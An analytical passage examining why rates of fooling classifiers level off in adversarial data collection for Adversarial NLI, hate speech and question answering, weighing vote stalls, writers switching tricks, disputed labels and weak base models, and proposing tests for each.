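To see whether stalls happen in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They first trained one network and kept only the examples it got right, which guaranteed that a network of that design could label all of them correctly. Software, rather than people, then found each classifier's failures and gave them more weight in the next round.

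They repeated the process 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on SNLI. On average, the vote's error levelled off above zero on both. The spread between runs hardly changed, which they say means that good runs stayed good and bad runs stayed bad. But the spread can stay constant even if runs change places, and their appendix suggests that runs did. In the photograph runs, the vote's error in round 4 was only weakly correlated with its error in round 25 (r = 0.18, not statistically significant).

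A better predictor was how closely a run resembled the bad example in the proof, where the vote is wrong whenever two classifiers make the same mistake. This resemblance, measured early in the run, had a correlation with the final error of 0.46 on photographs and 0.68 on SNLI, accounting for about 21% and 46% of the variation. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to occur in real training, at least in very small networks. These networks had about 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, while the hate speech model had 125 million and had already been trained on a large amount of text.

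The paper also offers a design with a stronger guarantee. The organisers train three classifiers as before and combine them by majority vote. Writers then try to fool the combined classifier, and the examples it gets wrong are added to the training data for a second group of three classifiers, and then for a third group. The final answer is a vote among the three groups.

If the original data match the population, the error is at most 543ε³. When ε is 1%, that is 0.054%, about half the 0.11% that the simpler design guarantees. But the new bound is lower only when ε is below about 2%. At 5% it is 6.8%, which is higher than the error of the first classifier alone, although the actual error may be lower. The organisers also have to train nine classifiers in sequence. They can't save time by running the groups in parallel, because separate teams of writers might find the same failures.

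### Looking for a stall in the real data

Scores on old test sets show no general loss of earlier gains, so the flat fooling rates probably don't come from new classifiers failing on texts that earlier ones got right. Such failures should have lowered those scores as the organisers added data. Instead, RoBERTa's accuracy on the first Adversarial NLI test set rose with each round of data. The hate speech model's score on its first test set doubled after the first retraining and rose slightly after each of the next two. These tests might still miss a few persistent failures.

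Researchers could test this directly by having people attack both the newest model and a majority vote of all the target models so far, without telling them which they were facing. If this kind of stall is occurring, the vote should be much harder to fool than the newest model. The newest model should also fail on some attacks that earlier models resisted, which the other three explanations don't predict.

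A vote would probably help less than in the example, where any two early classifiers share only one of their 20 errors. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of one copy of the round 2 model and one copy of the round 3 model.

### Did writers switch to other weaknesses?

A model can improve without its fooling rate falling if writers drop tricks that have stopped working and find new ones. Nie and colleagues labeled 500 development examples from each round of Adversarial NLI by hand to see what kinds of inference had fooled the models. An example could have several labels.

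| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Names and references | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Standard (negation, conjunction, cause and effect) | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Lexical (synonyms, antonyms) | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Tricky (wordplay, reordering, implied meaning) | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Outside knowledge | 53% | 59% | 63% |

This looks like a move away from numbers as the models learned to handle them, though the text of the paper gives 17% for numbers in round 3, not 10%. Later coding by Williams and colleagues supports the higher figure. One linguist spent several hundred hours coding all 3,200 development examples and found numerical reasoning in 40.8% of them in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The first two figures are slightly higher than those of Nie and colleagues. A round 3 figure of 17% would fit that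 pattern, whereas 10% would be only about half of the 20.3% the linguist found. The two coding schemes differ, so this makes 17% more likely but doesn't prove it.

The fuller coding also confirms the growth of lexical inferences, which are grouped there with negation and similar types under "basic". But tricky inferences fell slightly, from 29.5% to 25.6%.

The larger problem is that most round 3 passages didn't come from Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, which writers can easily turn into questions about numbers, while only 3.5% of the fiction examples involved numerical reasoning. Williams and colleagues report the types by round and by kind of text, so subtracting the first two rounds from the Wikipedia total gives an estimate for the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3.

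| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, Wikipedia (estimate) | Round 3, other texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 41% | 39% | 40% | 16% |
| Basic, including lexical | 31% | 41% | 42% | 52% |
| Reference | 25% | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| Tricky | 30% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Outside knowledge | 58% | 63% | 73% | 62% |

The share of numerical examples fell in round 3 because of the new texts. It didn't fall on Wikipedia passages, so the drop isn't evidence that writers had given up on numbers. The rise in basic inferences between rounds 1 and 2 is too large to be chance, but the organisers replaced BERT with RoBERTa at the same time, so the rise may have come from a difference in the two models' weaknesses.

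The figures for each type are also shares of successes, so a type's share can stay constant while its success rate falls. Multiplying each share by the validated fooling rate gives the number of successes per 100 attempts, though only roughly, partly because the organisers balanced the development sets by label. Numerical successes on Wikipedia passages fell from 7.5 to 3.1 and then 2.8. Successes that required outside knowledge fell from 10.7 to 5.1 and then stayed at 5.1. Retraining on the round 2 examples may therefore have helped a little with most types but not with missing knowledge, which would make sense because a few thousand examples can't supply all the facts a model might need.

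The hate speech data provide better evidence of switching. Animosity, which the models missed more often than other common types of hate, grew from 15% to 29% of hateful entries between rounds 2 and 4. But as calculated earlier, this shift added only about 3 percentage points to the rate of missed hate.

Broad types can also hide changes in tactics. If a model learns to calculate ages, a writer can switch to asking it to count the people in a list, and both attacks will be classed as numerical. To detect switching, the organisers would have to code every attempt, including failures, by its specific trick. If writers are switching, old tricks will succeed less often and writers will try new ones more. The organisers could also ask some writers to use only the previous round's tricks. If switching is keeping the fooling rate up, those writers should fool the model much less often than writers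 who can choose any trick.

### Disputed labels

Some successful attempts to fool a model may reflect disagreement among people more than a mistake by the model. If people would split evenly between two labels for an example, a model will disagree with the writer about half the time, however well it is trained. Such examples would keep the fooling rate from falling below a certain level.

Texts without a clear label could also come to fill much of the training data. Shirali and colleagues analyse a case in which some texts have random labels. Suppose these are 10% of all texts, and the classifier's errors on clearly labelled texts amount to another 2% of all texts. The classifier will get half of the randomly labelled texts wrong, which is 5% of all texts, so they make up 5/7 of its failures. If the organisers then mix the failures equally with the original data, randomly labelled texts make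 up 41% of the new training set. The better the classifier does on clearly labelled texts, the larger this share becomes.

The calculation leaves out validation, which removes only some disputed examples. In Adversarial NLI, a third validator breaks ties between the first two. If people split evenly between two labels on an example, there is a 1/4 chance that the first two validators both support the writer, and a 1/4 chance that they disagree and the third supports the writer. The example therefore passes half the time.

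If such examples made up a share c of all attempts, they would add about c/4 to the validated fooling rate, because the model would disagree with the writer about half the time, and the validators would then agree with the writer in about half of those cases. About 28% of all attempts would have to be this evenly disputed to explain the whole 6.92% rate on Wikipedia passages in round 3.

The available checks suggest a much lower figure. The linguist in the study by Williams and colleagues disagreed with the recorded label on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of development examples in rounds 1 to 3, and considered about 3% of all examples ambiguous. If about 5% of confirmed successes in round 3 were faulty, removing them would lower the overall validated rate only from 8.6% to about 8.2%. This evidence depends mostly on one person's judgment, but the later success of stronger models also supports a lower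 figure. Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% on the saved test sets, which would be hard to achieve if a large share of the labels were arbitrary.

Validators' agreement declined only slightly. Nie and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and found 0.72 in round 1, 0.69 in round 2 and 0.68 in round 3. These figures cover only the development and test sets, from which the organisers had already removed the unconfirmed examples. Disputes affect the raw fooling rate much more. In round 3 that rate was 17.47%, of which 8.9 percentage points were apparent successes that validators didn't confirm.

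Agreement on hate speech fell much further. Vidgen and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares disagreement with the level expected by chance. It was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, so disagreement rose from about 19% of the chance level to 48%. Some of the disagreement was not about whether an entry was hateful, because validators could also flag an entry that seemed unrealistic or whose type or target of hate they disagreed about, and the calculation counts flags as votes that the entry was incorrect.

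The timing only partly supports a floor on the fooling rate. Agreement dropped most between rounds 2 and 3, when the overall fooling rate was still falling. But the model also missed more hateful entries in round 3, and disputed cases could explain part of that increase.

Experts reviewed 760 disputed entries in round 2, 981 in round 3 and 967 in round 4. If the model got all 967 wrong, they would account for 9.5 points of the 27.7% fooling rate in round 4. Some disputes never reached an expert, because a single objection to an original entry wasn't enough to send it to one. Even so, disputed labels are unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors.

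A larger panel could show whether disagreement over labels keeps the fooling rate from falling further. Suppose 20 new people label each attempt without seeing the writer's label or the model's answer. If disagreement is the cause, the fooling rate will keep falling on examples where the panel is nearly unanimous and level off only where it is split. Changing the base model shouldn't lower the rate much on the split examples.

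### A base model that can't learn the pattern

The model may also be too weak to learn from the examples, even when they are sound. The clearest case is BiDAF, the oldest of the three question-answering models in *Beat the AI*. Training it on questions written to fool it helped little more than retraining it on the old data with a new random seed. BERT and RoBERTa gained far more from the questions written to fool them.

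But RoBERTa gained almost as much from the BiDAF questions as from those written against RoBERTa, so poor labels probably don't explain why BiDAF failed to learn.

BiDAF's problem may have been partly how it was trained, not just the size or design of its network. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from large amounts of text before they saw any questions, and the organisers chose to collect only 10,000 training questions per model partly because such networks need less data. BiDAF might have learned more from a million questions. Its fooling rate would probably have hardly changed if writers had attacked it again after retraining, but nobody tried this.

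The evidence that the base model was the limit is weaker for Adversarial NLI. The RoBERTa models attacked in rounds 2 and 3 did worse on those rounds' test sets than BERT and XLNet, two other pretrained models. Nie and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that writers had found weaknesses that "cannot be mitigated by more examples alone". RoBERTa was bound to do badly on test sets made up of examples that had fooled it, and adding the round 2 examples to its training data more than doubled its accuracy on the round 2 test.

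After training on all three rounds, XLNet scored 50.7% on the round 2 test and 48.3% on the round 3 test, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for RoBERTa. Switching to another network of the same generation helped only a little. Much newer models do far better, which suggests that RoBERTa lacked some of the ability or knowledge the examples required. But those models also differ in training data and methods, and no one has measured how retraining them on attacks would change their live fooling rates.

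Testing this explanation would take four models. The organisers would train a small and a large base model with the attack examples, and another copy of each with the same number of ordinary examples. The same writers would then attack all four. To show that the small model had reached its limit, the attack examples would have to lower the large model's fooling rate by much more than the small one's. It wouldn't be enough for the large models to be harder to fool with both kinds of training.
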